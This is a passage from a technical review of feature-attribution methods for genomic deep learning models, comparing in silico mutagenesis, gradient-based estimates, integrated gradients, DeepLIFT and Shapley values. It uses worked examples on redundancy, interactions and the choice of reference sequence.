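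These figures compare variants across many genes or regions, while an importance map compares positions within one sequence, so the figures don't directly measure a map's accuracy. They are still a reason to be cautious about reading a letter's height as the size of a biological effect.

A change in the output is even weaker evidence of a biological effect when the output isn't a biological measurement. In *The Dark Regulome*, the output is the model's average success at predicting the letters near the start of a gene. If masking an element lowers that average, the element helped the model predict those letters. It could have helped because the two stretches resemble each other, even if the element doesn't regulate the gene.

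### The cost of 3L runs

A full ISM map of AlphaGenome's million-letter input would take three million runs, so users restrict the map to the part of the input they care about. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* runs AlphaGenome's ISM only in a 170-letter window around each variant, which requires 510 substitutions.

*fastISM* reduces computation differently, by skipping calculations whose results can't have changed. In a convolutional network, each unit in the early layers receives input from only a short stretch of sequence. If the first layer's filters are 19 letters wide, a mutation in the middle of a 1,000-letter sequence changes that layer's results at only 19 positions. The program stores all the intermediate results for the original sequence and recomputes only those that the mutation can affect. For a network similar to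 Basset, this reduces the calculations per variant from about 271 million to 15.5 million, without approximation.

Nair and colleagues measured speed-ups of 10 to 15 times for two Basset designs, but only 1.6 to 2.1 times for BPNet. BPNet's later layers combine widely spaced positions, so one mutation affects a large part of those layers. Transformers should benefit even less, since their attention layers can connect every position with every other.

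ISM also needs less compute than one might expect when a model has many outputs. One run shows how a mutation affects all of them, while methods based on backpropagation need a separate backward pass for each output. For BPNet's profile of 1,000 outputs, integrated gradients took about 150 times as long as *fastISM*.

### Estimating every substitution from one gradient

For a single output, the gradient offers a much cheaper estimate. Near the present sequence x, a first-order Taylor approximation treats the function as a straight line in every direction:

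f(x′) ≈ f(x) + Σ g(j,c) · (x′(j,c) − x(j,c)), summed over all positions j and letters c.

Replacing letter a with letter b at position i changes only two of the input numbers. The number for a falls from 1 to 0, and the number for b rises from 0 to 1. All other terms in the sum are zero, which leaves

f(x with b at position i) − f(x) ≈ g(i,b) − g(i,a).

The estimated change is the gradient for the new letter minus the gradient for the old one. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for all 3L substitutions. In the additive example from the first section, the weights for A and G were 2 and 0, so the estimate for replacing A with G is 0 − 2 = −2, which equals the true change. Adding 5 to every weight at the position doesn't change the estimate, because 5 − 7 is also −2.

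Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, call this method TISM, for Taylor-approximated ISM. They also show that if the estimates are summarised as OpenSpliceAI summarises ISM, the score for the letter present at a position is its gradient minus the mean of the four gradients there. This is the centred gradient, which Majdandzic and colleagues had already reached by a geometrical argument. Centring therefore removes noise and also turns the gradient into an estimate of the average effect of mutating the letter.

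It's still an estimate from the slope at one point, so it misses the effect of a saturated feature just as the gradient does.

### How well the estimate works

Sasse and colleagues tested TISM on a network that predicts how accessible a 251-letter stretch of DNA is in 81 types of mouse immune cell. They computed ISM and TISM for 9,158 stretches from a chromosome held out of training, which gave 741,798 pairs of maps. The average correlation within a pair was 0.7, and 87 percent of the pairs reached at least 0.6. The two maps generally showed the same motifs, although some appeared only in TISM. At a correlation of 0.7, a straight-line fit to one set of scores accounts for only about half the variation in the other.

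For comparison, Sasse and colleagues trained the same network four times from different random starting weights. ISM maps from different copies had an average correlation of 0.58, which is lower than the correlation between TISM and ISM maps from the same network. They take this as evidence that the approximation is good enough to study what the model has learned about gene regulation.

That argument is reasonable for someone interested in biology, who has to accept the differences between networks anyway. It doesn't help someone who wants to explain one particular network, because the other three are irrelevant to that explanation.

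The gain in speed is enormous. For ten sequences of 20,000 letters, ISM took 6,127 seconds and TISM took 0.75.

The agreement between ISM and TISM doesn't indicate how well a model predicts. During training, their correlation peaked at 0.85 after seven passes through the data, then fell to 0.71 after eleven, when the network predicted new sequences best. Training on 5 percent of the data also raised the agreement but made the predictions worse. Sasse and colleagues suspect that a network first learns simple additive effects, which a straight line captures well, and later learns effects that a straight line can't capture. Using ReLUs throughout lowered the agreement to 0.61 without harming the predictions.

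### A model on which the estimate fails

The study of protein-coding RNA from the first section shows how large the gap can become. The gradient-based estimates did much worse on the network that also learned to translate RNA into protein than on the plain classifier. Yet the translating network classified RNA more accurately, and its ISM maps were more reproducible, with a median correlation of 0.857 between retrained copies against 0.526 for the classifier. TISM would almost certainly look bad here under the comparison that made it look good on mouse DNA, because the retrained copies agree so well with each other.

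The study measures effects on the difference between two logits, so a saturated probability can't be the cause. The explanation may be what the network learned. The translating network responded strongly to the loss of a start codon and to new stop codons early in the coding region, while the classifier hardly responded to either. Suppose a hidden unit becomes active only when a stop codon such as UGA is complete. At UGG the unit is off and its slope is zero, so the gradient doesn't show the effect of changing the last G to an A.

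The study's own remedy is mutation-directed integrated gradients. Ordinary integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path between a reference and the sequence. The modified version uses a separate path for each possible new letter. To estimate mutations to G, it starts at the real sequence and moves a fraction β of the way towards a sequence made up entirely of G's. It averages the gradients along this path and then takes the same difference as before:

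estimated change = β × (average gradient for the new letter − average gradient for the old letter).

With a very small β, this is the Taylor estimate multiplied by a constant. A larger β includes slopes from further along the substitution, which helps if the curve bends. But the path changes every position at once, so a β that is too large gives the slopes of a sequence that is mostly G's. The best values were 0.25 for the translating network and 0.1 for the classifier.

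This improved on the Taylor estimate, but a gap between the two networks remained. The errors partly cancelled when the researchers averaged the scores over many RNAs to get a typical profile along the molecule. The averaged estimates for the translating network correlated with ISM at 0.830 for coding RNA and 0.969 for noncoding RNA. For the classifier, both figures were above 0.99. The gradient-based estimate is therefore more useful for finding general patterns in a large collection than for predicting the effect of a single mutation in a single RNA. It is also fast enough for a large collection. Processing about 52,000 sequences took slightly more than a day on one graphics processor, and the researchers estimated that ISM would take 7 to 22 times as long.

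There is little evidence from newer models. Zhou and colleagues compared five methods in 2026, including ISM, and one of their models, Nucleotide Transformer v3, dates from 2025, but they didn't include the Taylor estimate. Nagai and colleagues give a reason why the figure of 0.7 may not apply to newer models. Researchers train these models for accuracy, not smoothness, and a function that is rough on a small scale can have unstable gradients even if it predicts new data well. Anyone who wants to use gradients on a new model can first check them against ISM on a short window in a few sequences.

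### Two methods with the same blind spot

Passing that check shows only that the gradient predicts the effects of single substitutions. Suppose a sequence contains two copies of a motif and either one is enough for the full output. With a and b equal to 1 when a copy is present and 0 when it is absent, a simple model is

f = a + b − ab.

With both copies present, the output is 1. Removing the first copy leaves it at 1, so the counterfactual effect is 0. The gradient for the first copy is 1 − b, which is also 0. The same holds for the second copy. Both methods therefore give each copy a score of 0, even though removing both copies lowers the output from 1 to 0. Sasse and colleagues compare this to knocking out a gene when a related gene can perform its function.

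They also suggest using disagreement between ISM and TISM to find sequences with strong interactions between letters. This might find some, but it would miss this example. The function is a straight line in a when b is fixed, and in b when a is fixed, so the Taylor estimate is exact for any single change despite the strong interaction. The two methods can also disagree without any interaction, if the function curves between two letters at one position.

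Testing variants one at a time can miss their combined effect, which matters for predictions about people, who carry many variants at once. *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* estimates the effect of each mutation by inserting it alone into a million-letter reference sequence. If a person had two variants that each destroyed one copy of a motif, and either copy was enough on its own, both estimates would be zero, and so would their sum. Detecting the loss would require running the model with both variants in the sequence.

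## Contribution measured against a reference sequence

Contribution scores treat the two redundant motifs differently because they compare the sequence with a reference. For the model f = a + b − ab and a reference with neither copy, completeness requires the two scores to add up to 1, so they can't both be zero. Completeness doesn't determine how to split that total between the copies. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each copy ½ here, but they use different rules, which give different answers on other functions.

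### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the reference x′ to the sequence x, changing all the inputs together. It averages the gradient along the line and multiplies the average by the distance that the input has moved:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂x(i) at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα.

For the redundant pair, the point a fraction α of the way from the reference to the sequence is (α, α), and the slope for the first copy there is 1 − α. The slope falls from 1 at the reference to 0 at the sequence, with an average of ½. The ordinary gradient is 0 because it is the slope at the sequence itself.

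Completeness follows from basic calculus. Let F(α) be the output at fraction α. By the chain rule,

F′(α) = Σ (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∂f/∂x(i), summed over all inputs i.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives F(1) − F(0) = f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the scores on the right.

A program replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points. According to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of the difference in output, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness also provides a check. If the total doesn't match the difference in output, the calculation needs more points.

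The proof does not require a straight line, so any smooth path from the reference to the sequence gives scores with the right total. The check therefore tests only the arithmetic. For the product a × b, with both inputs rising from 0 to 1, raising a first scores a at 0 and b at 1, raising b first reverses the scores, and the straight line scores each at ½.

The usual argument for the straight line is symmetry. It is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role in the function and match each other in both the sequence and the reference. This requirement is sensible, but an average over several paths, such as Shapley values, can also meet it.

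A path method also needs the gradient to exist along its path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that networks with ReLUs or max functions don't guarantee this. For min(a, b) with both inputs equal to 1 and a reference of zero, a = b at every point on the line between them, so the gradient doesn't exist anywhere on it. Software still returns numbers, but how it divides the contribution between a and b depends on how the program breaks ties.

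In DNA, the points along the line between the reference and the input aren't real sequences. Halfway between a uniform reference and an A, a position holds 0.625 of an A and 0.125 of each other letter. Halfway between an all-zero reference and an A, it holds 0.5 of an A and nothing else, so its values sum to 0.5 instead of 1.

The choice of reference determines whether the arbitrary constant in a position's four gradients affects that position's total score. If the reference is a letter or a mixture of letters, the four input changes sum to 0, so the constant cancels. With an all-zero reference they sum to 1, so the constant stays in the score.

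### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT runs the network on both the sequence and the reference, records the activation of every unit, and then computes its scores in a single backward pass. For a unit with activation t on the sequence and t⁰ on the reference, the difference from reference is Δt = t − t⁰. The contributions of the unit's inputs must add up to Δt, which applies completeness to each unit inside the network.

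Shrikumar and colleagues define a multiplier as a contribution divided by the change that produced it:

m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx.

A multiplier is like a slope, but measured over the whole step from the reference. Multipliers combine by the same chain rule as slopes:

m(x→z) = Σ m(x→y) × m(y→z), summed over the units y between x and z.

Each kind of operation has its own rule for setting the multiplier. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinear unit with one input, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid, the **Rescale** rule sets the multiplier to Δy/Δx. In the saturated model p = sigmoid(10x), the sigmoid's input rises from 0 to 10 and its output from 0.5 to 0.99995, so the multiplier is about 0.05. Multiplying by the weight of 10 gives x a score of about 0.5, while the gradient there is 0.00045.

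Rescale uses one multiplier for everything that enters a unit, which can hide positive and negative evidence that cancel. The **RevealCancel** rule splits the change in the unit's input into a positive part Δx⁺ and a negative part Δx⁻. With h for the unit's function, the effect of the positive part is

Δy⁺ = ½[h(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − h(x⁰)] + ½[h(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − h(x⁰ + Δx⁻)].

This averages the effect of adding the positive part first and adding it second. Swapping the two parts gives Δy⁻.

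### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. For a model, start from the reference and switch the inputs to their values in the sequence one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each switch. The change for a given input depends on which inputs came before it, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. With n inputs, this is

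φ(i) = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T with i) − v(T)], summed over all sets T that don't contain i.

v(T) is the output when the inputs in T come from the sequence x and the rest come from the reference x′. If the inputs are switched from the reference to the sequence one at a time, the changes in output add up to f(x) − f(x′) whatever the order, so each input's average change across orders, summed over all inputs, gives the same total.

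A 200-letter sequence has 2²⁰⁰ such sets, far too many to run, but one can sample orders instead. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) did this for the simulated GATA1 and TAL1 task, with about 800,000 iterations for each of 50 sequences, and used the results to judge methods that need less computation. DeepLIFT with Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer came closest to these results among the methods based on backpropagation.

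Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made Shapley values popular in machine learning under the name SHAP. Two approximations are common for neural networks, and both use many references. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over them. Expected gradients, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced, averages integrated gradients:

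EG(i) = average over x′ and α of [(x(i) − x′(i)) × ∂f/∂x(i) at x′ + α(x − x′)].

The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the references. Each sample draws a new reference and a new α, so the same gradient calls can be used to estimate the averages over both.

Neither DeepLIFT nor expected gradients computes Shapley values exactly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (2024) lists independent inputs and a linearised network among the conditions under which DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values. If every reference is the same, expected gradients reduces to integrated gradients, which can differ from the Shapley value.

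### The same reference, different scores

The function min(a, b) shows how much these methods can disagree. For a = 2, b = 1 and a reference of (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1.

| Method | Score for a | Score for b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
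| Setting one input to 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For integrated gradients, the line runs through the points (2α, α). Along this line b is always the smaller input, so the slope with respect to a is 0 and b receives the entire contribution.

The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two possible orders. If a goes first, the output stays at min(2, 0) = 0, and b then raises it to 1, so b gets the 1. If b goes first, a gets the 1. Each input therefore averages 0.5.

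DeepLIFT needs a network, so we write the minimum of a and b as a − max(0, a − b), where the max is a ReLU. The ReLU receives 2 from a and −1 from b, and outputs 1. Its input and output are both 1 above their reference values, so the Rescale multiplier is 1 and the contributions of 2 and −1 pass through unchanged. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from a, so the final contributions are 2 − 2 = 0 for a and 0 − (−1) = 1 for b.

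Under RevealCancel, the positive part has an effect of 2 when added first and 1 when added second, for an average of 1.5. The negative part has effects of 0 and −1, for an average of −0.5. The final scores are 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 for a and 0.5 for b.

Shrikumar and colleagues call it misleading to give one input all the credit, because the output requires both. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". The better answer probably depends on what the inputs are. If a and b are two ingredients and someone increases both in proportion, b limits the output throughout, so (0, 1) is a good description. Motifs are usually either present or absent, and if the output requires both, (0.5, 0.5) is better. In a DNA network, a and b could be hidden units that detect two motifs. Integrated gradients would then give no credit to the motif with the stronger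 match, which fits the missed TAL1 motifs in the simulation.

However, when a unit stays below its threshold because its input is only noise, RevealCancel can give nonzero scores to the positive and negative parts of that input, whereas Rescale gives it zero. This is why Shrikumar and colleagues preferred the mixture of rules for DNA.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ on smooth functions too. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) shows that integrated gradients divides each joint term of a function's Taylor expansion in proportion to the exponents. With a zero reference, it therefore assigns two thirds of the value of a² × b to a and one third to b. The Shapley value assigns half to each, because the term is zero unless both are present.

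DeepLIFT scores can even differ between two networks that compute exactly the same function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* compares

- max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)), and
- max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂)).

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a zero reference, both outputs rise from 0 to 1. In the first network, the input to the final ReLU rises from −1 to 1, so Rescale gives it a multiplier of ½, and the scores for x₁ and x₂ are 1.5 and −0.5. In the second, that input rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the scores are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, because it depends only on the function a network computes. A difference between the DeepLIFT maps of two trained networks may therefore come from how the networks are built rather than from what they predict.

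### When the methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues clarified these relationships by writing DeepLIFT with Rescale and layer-wise relevance propagation as altered gradients. Both methods multiply weights and slopes along every path through the network, as ordinary backpropagation does, but replace the slope of each nonlinear unit h(z):

- layer-wise relevance propagation uses h(z)/z, and multiplies the result by the input;
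- DeepLIFT uses (h(z) − h(z⁰))/(z − z⁰), and multiplies the result by the input's difference from the reference.

They used this to prove two equivalences. If all the nonlinear units are ReLUs, layer-wise relevance propagation equals gradient times input, because h(z)/z is then the same as the slope. If the network has no additive constants and every nonlinear unit gives 0 for an input of 0, layer-wise relevance propagation equals DeepLIFT with a zero reference. The zero reference then makes every z⁰ and h(z⁰) zero, so the two methods' replacement slopes are the same.

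A ReLU network without additive constants meets both conditions, so all three methods give the same map. Integrated gradients from zero gives that map too, because scaling the input of such a network scales its output by the same factor, so the gradient stays constant along the line from zero to the input. The network for min(a, b) has no additive constants, which is why integrated gradients and Rescale agreed on it. But most trained networks do have them, and they can make the methods disagree widely, as in the threshold jump described earlier.

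No general proof shows that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give the same scores. Ancona and colleagues found very high correlations between them in most of their tests on images and text, and concluded that DeepLIFT is usually a good, faster approximation. The exception was a recurrent network whose units multiply activations. In such networks, this form of DeepLIFT isn't complete, meaning that its scores may not add up to the change in output. For example, the function max(0, x₁ − 1) × max(0, x₂) rises by 1 between the reference (0, 0) and the point (2, 1). DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2, while integrated gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25. Attention layers also multiply activations, so transformers need either a special rule for multiplication or another method.

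### The reference sets the question

Changing the reference can change an attribution map more than changing the method. For example, a model might output the product of two motifs, f = a × b, for a sequence in which the second motif exists only because of a mutation. With a reference that has neither motif, integrated gradients gives each motif ½. Sarpong and Commey compute the same example with a reference of (1, 0), which here is the sequence before the mutation, and the scores become 0 and 1. Every letter of the first motif scores zero because it is the same in the sequence and the reference.

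Both answers are correct. Comparing the sequence with the first reference shows why it is more active than one with no motifs, and comparing it with the second shows why the mutation raised the activity. Someone who looked only at the second map could wrongly conclude that the first motif doesn't matter, although the output would fall to zero without it.

Three kinds of reference are common for DNA. An all-zero reference puts four zeros at every position. *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants* treats this as a sequence of unknown letters. A background reference puts the typical letter frequencies at every position, such as 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, C, G and T. A dinucleotide-shuffled reference rearranges the letters of the input sequence while keeping the count of each pair of neighbouring letters. *UniChrom*, which describes a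 model of contacts between distant stretches of DNA, explains that this preserves the share of G and C but breaks up motifs.

A model that adds 0.1 for every G or C and ignores everything else would output 12 for a 200-letter sequence containing 120 Gs and Cs.

| Reference | Output for the reference | Score of each G or C | Score of each A or T | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 12 |
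| Background frequencies | 8 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 4 |
| Many shuffled copies, averaged | 12 | about 0.04 | about −0.06 | 0 |

With shuffled references, the scores add up to zero because this model uses only composition, which shuffling doesn't change. This helps someone looking for motifs, since composition no longer adds to the total, but it makes it harder to tell how much of a prediction comes from composition.

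Shuffled references also have the advantage of being real sequences, whereas the model was never trained on mixtures of letters. But a single shuffled copy makes a poor reference because, by chance, it matches the original at roughly a quarter of positions, and those positions all score zero. Averaging the scores over several copies reduces this noise. In the first section's example, where the four letters have weights of 2, 1, 0 and 1, the A has an average score of 1. If the shuffled letter is equally likely to be any of the four, the score has a standard deviation of 0.71 with one copy, 0.22 with ten and 0.07 with a hundred.

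Published studies differ in how many shuffled copies of a sequence they use as references. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) used 10; *ChromBPNet*, a model of DNA accessibility, used 20; and *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo* used 100. The first study used shuffled references for DeepSHAP but all zeros for integrated gradients, so if its two maps of a sequence differ, the cause could be the method, the reference or both.

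### A simulation with known effects

Koenen and Wright tested the influence of the reference on data where they knew the true formula:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise.

X₁ and X₂ are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, X₃ is uniform between −1 and 2, and X₄ is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. They trained a ReLU network on 2,000 examples, computed scores for 1,000 others, and sorted the methods into four groups:

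1. **Prediction-sensitive methods**, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad, measure how the output responds to small changes.
2. **Fixed-reference methods**, such as gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation, imply a reference that the user doesn't choose, usually zero.
3. **Reference-based methods**, such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, use a single reference that the user chooses.
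4. **Shapley-based methods**, such as DeepSHAP and expected gradients, measure contributions from the average prediction over many references.

A calculation shows what to expect from each group. Suppose a model has learned the formula exactly. For the input X₁ = 1, X₂ = 2, X₃ = 1 and X₄ = 1, its output is 5.

| Method | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
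| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients from the mean input | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 2.35 |
| Expected gradients over the data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The gradients add up to the output only by coincidence. X₂ ties for first under gradient times input and for last under expected gradients. X₃ has four different scores, although the model treats it separately from the other inputs. The last two rows differ because one measures from the average input and the other from the average output. The mean of X₃ is 0.5, whose square is 0.25, while the mean of X₃² is 1.

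The trained network behaved much like this. The gradient was close to 1 for X₁, X₂ and X₄, whatever their values. X₂ also showed the shift described in the first section when the reference changed from zero to the mean.

In further simulations with 12 inputs, Koenen and Wright compared each input's scores with its true effects across many examples. Scores from the Shapley-based methods, and from the reference-based methods with the mean as their reference, correlated strongly with the true effects. Correlation ignores constant shifts, so this result supports Koenen and Wright's view that different references cause most of the disagreement.

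The gradient did badly on that test but well on another, which was to distinguish the inputs the formula used from those it didn't. For linear effects, it separated the two almost perfectly. Reference-based methods did noticeably worse, even with the mean as reference. One likely reason is that an important input scores zero whenever it equals its reference value, while its gradient stays the same.

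These simulations contain no interactions between inputs and no correlated inputs. They isolate the effect of the reference well, but can't show how much disagreement arises because methods divide joint effects differently, as in the min example. Regulatory DNA has many joint effects, so the reference probably explains a smaller share of the disagreement there.

### Two ways to leave an input out

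Shapley values need the output when only some of the inputs are "present", and there are two ways to define it when the reference is a whole distribution. The interventional definition fixes the present inputs and draws the others from the distribution regardless of them:

v(T) = average of f(x_T, X_rest).

The conditional definition draws the others only from cases that match the present inputs:

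v(T) = average of f(X), given that X_T = x_T.

The two definitions are the same if the inputs are independent. If the inputs are correlated, a present input carries information about the absent ones, and the conditional definition includes that information in the present input's contribution.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the consequence with a model that ignores its second input, f = x₁. The two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the average output under the interventional definition is ½ with nothing present, 1 with x₁ present and ½ with only x₂ present, so x₁ scores ½ and x₂ scores 0. Under the conditional definition, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the average output with only x₂ present is 1. Each input then scores ¼, although the model never uses x₂.

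Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional definition because a program's inputs cause its output, and an attribution should describe what happens when one sets those inputs. They say that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally but approximated it interventionally for convenience. If Janzing and colleagues are right, the approximation was better than the definition, and attempts to improve it by estimating the conditional version make it worse.

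The objection to the interventional definition is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. In the example, it needs the output for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which never occur together, so training does not determine what a real network would predict there. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland favored the conditional definition for this reason in work on risk management.

The difference between interventional and conditional effects depends on how strongly the inputs are related. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) use the model 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, where X₃ is −1 or 1 and X₄ varies around X₃ with a standard deviation of 1. If only X₄ is present and equals 1, its interventional effect is 2. Its conditional effect also includes the expected value of X₃ given that X₄ is 1, which is about 0.76, for a total of 2.76. They prove that, for a fixed way of dividing interactions,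 the difference comes entirely from the dependence between inputs. Among data points where X₃ is 1, X₄ adds no information about X₃, so the two definitions agree on X₄.

Suppose that binding sites for two factors usually occur together in DNA, but the model responds only to the first site. A conditional score would credit both sites, while an interventional score would credit only the first. The interventional definition is therefore the natural choice for finding out what a model uses. The conditional definition is better for finding out which letters would most help an observer predict the model's output when the rest are unknown.

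DeepSHAP and expected gradients with shuffled references are interventional, because the replacement letters don't depend on which of the original letters remain. For the same reason, an input that combines letters from the original and a dinucleotide-shuffled copy can have unusual pairs of neighbours where the two meet, even though the pairs within the copy are realistic.

### No reference is neutral

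Critics object that reference-relative scores depend on an input meant to represent "nothing", when no such input exists. Ancona and colleagues point out that the reference must be a possible input, so the model can't distinguish a missing feature from one that happens to have the reference value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) makes a similar point about images, where every choice of reference involves its own assumption about what a missing feature is. A black reference, for instance, gives no credit to black pixels, even if the model relies on them.

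*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a reference with a score near zero and no signal. Even the first condition is hard to meet with some DNA models. The TBP model in *Recovery Rates*, for example, scored random sequences higher than real binding sites. With random sequences as references, the attributions for a binding site would have to add up to about −0.24 on average. Nearly any attribution map with that total would be hard to read as an explanation of why the protein binds.

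*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes how to average any reference-based method over a distribution of references, so that no single reference dominates. This deals well with accidents, such as a shuffled copy that happens to contain a motif. But someone still has to choose the distribution, and averaging over a hundred random sequences would give the TBP model the same negative total as using one typical random sequence.

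Another approach is to choose a reference that suits the problem. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains how models classify microscope slides of tissue, compares slides that contain tumours with patches from slides that don't. An all-zero reference could have an unintended meaning for the model, and the dataset mean would lean towards the more common class. *FRInGe* (2026) mentions a similar result from particle physics, where averaging over background events gave more meaningful scores than a zero reference. In DNA, the unmutated sequence would be the natural reference for a mutation, and inaccessible regions could be the reference for a model of accessibility. But inaccessible regions may also differ from accessible ones in composition, and that difference would then appear in the map again.

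Choosing a reference in this way accepts the objection. The scores then measure differences from that particular reference, and Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" The answer has to be reported with the map. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) found that changing only the reference substantially changed the integrated-gradients scores of a network trained on a simple model of atmospheric convection. It warns that an "important" variable may simply be the one furthest from its reference value. Sarpong and Commey want papers to report the reference and the definition of absence along with the method. For shuffled DNA, it would also help to report the number of copies, since ten can leave visible noise that a hundred would mostly remove.

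## Redundancy and cooperation between positions

Methods can disagree even when they use the same reference. For min(a, b), five methods compared the same inputs with the same reference and gave three different answers. They differed because neither input raises the output without the other, and the methods handle joint effects differently. For two features, a short calculation shows how far apart the answers must be.

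### The identity for two features

A feature here can be a letter, a motif or any other part of the sequence, and "absent" means that it has its reference value. Two features allow four inputs and so four outputs: f(0,0) with neither feature, f(1,0) and f(0,1) with one of them, and f(1,1) with both. The insertion effects are the changes from adding each feature alone to the reference:

m₁ = f(1,0) − f(0,0) and m₂ = f(0,1) − f(0,0).

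The interaction is whatever the pair adds beyond those two effects:

I = f(1,1) − f(0,0) − m₁ − m₂.

The interaction term I is negative when the features are redundant and positive when they cooperate. The total difference from the reference is D = m₁ + m₂ + I.

Removing feature 1 from the full sequence leaves feature 2 in place, so the output changes by

f(1,1) − f(0,1) = (m₁ + m₂ + I) − m₂ = m₁ + I.

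Removing either feature eliminates their interaction, I, so each feature's removal effect includes all of it. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. Feature 1 contributes m₁ if it is added first and m₁ + I if it is added second, so its Shapley value is m₁ + I/2.

| Quantity | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion effect | m₁ | m₂ | D − I |
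| Shapley share | m₁ + I/2 | m₂ + I/2 | D |
| Removal effect | m₁ + I | m₂ + I | D + I |

So the removal effects add up to the total difference plus I. Their sum is less than the total under redundancy and greater under cooperation. All three rows agree only if I is zero. Otherwise the Shapley share lies halfway between the other two.

The gradient has no row because it depends on how the function behaves between the four inputs, which the four outputs don't determine. If the output changes linearly with each feature while the other stays fixed, the gradient at the full sequence equals the removal effect. If the output curves, the gradient can take almost any value.

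### Three worked cases

The reference is (0, 0) in each of these models, with an output of 0, and the sequence is (1, 1).

| Model | Insertion effects | I | Gradients | Removal effects | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 1 and 1 | −1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| a × b | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 − (1 − 0.9a)(1 − 0.5b) | 0.9 and 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.45 and 0.05 | 0.45 and 0.05 | 0.675 and 0.275 |

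The first model behaves like the earlier redundant pair, a + b − ab, except that here the gradient is zero because a + b is 2 and the function is flat beyond 1. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) use a small network of this kind to show that perturbation, like gradients, can fail. Removing a feature gave the right answer in the sigmoid example, where a single feature was saturated, but it fails under joint saturation because the other feature keeps the output at 1.

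DeepLIFT does give both features credit here. The network can compute the function as 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b). From the reference to the sequence, the ReLU's input falls by 2 and its output by 1, so the Rescale multiplier is ½ and each feature scores 0.5.

The product a × b, the earlier example of two motifs that work only together, has the same Shapley shares as min(1, a + b), where either feature alone is enough. The shares alone therefore don't show whether removing one feature would reduce the output to zero or leave it unchanged.

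The last model describes two binding sites that proteins occupy with probabilities p = 0.9 and q = 0.5. Its output is the probability that at least one site is occupied, 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.95. Removing the strong site lowers the output to 0.5, and removing the weak one lowers it to 0.9. The strong site looks nine times as important as the weak one when measured by removal, about 2.5 times by Shapley share and 1.8 times by insertion.

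The proteins in this model bind independently, so a nonzero I doesn't require any contact between them. I is nonzero because the second protein makes no difference when the first is already there. The interaction disappears on the scale −log(1 − output), which is exactly additive here, with contributions of 2.30 from the strong site and 0.69 from the weak one.

### Many copies and many letters

If a sequence has k copies of a motif and any one is enough, the model becomes min(1, x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k). When the copies are added one at a time, the first gets the full credit of 1. Each copy comes first in 1/k of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/k. With two or more copies, removing any single one has no effect. Ten copies would have Shapley values of 0.1 each, and a reader might overlook them in favour of an unrelated motif that scores 0.3, although together they account for 1.

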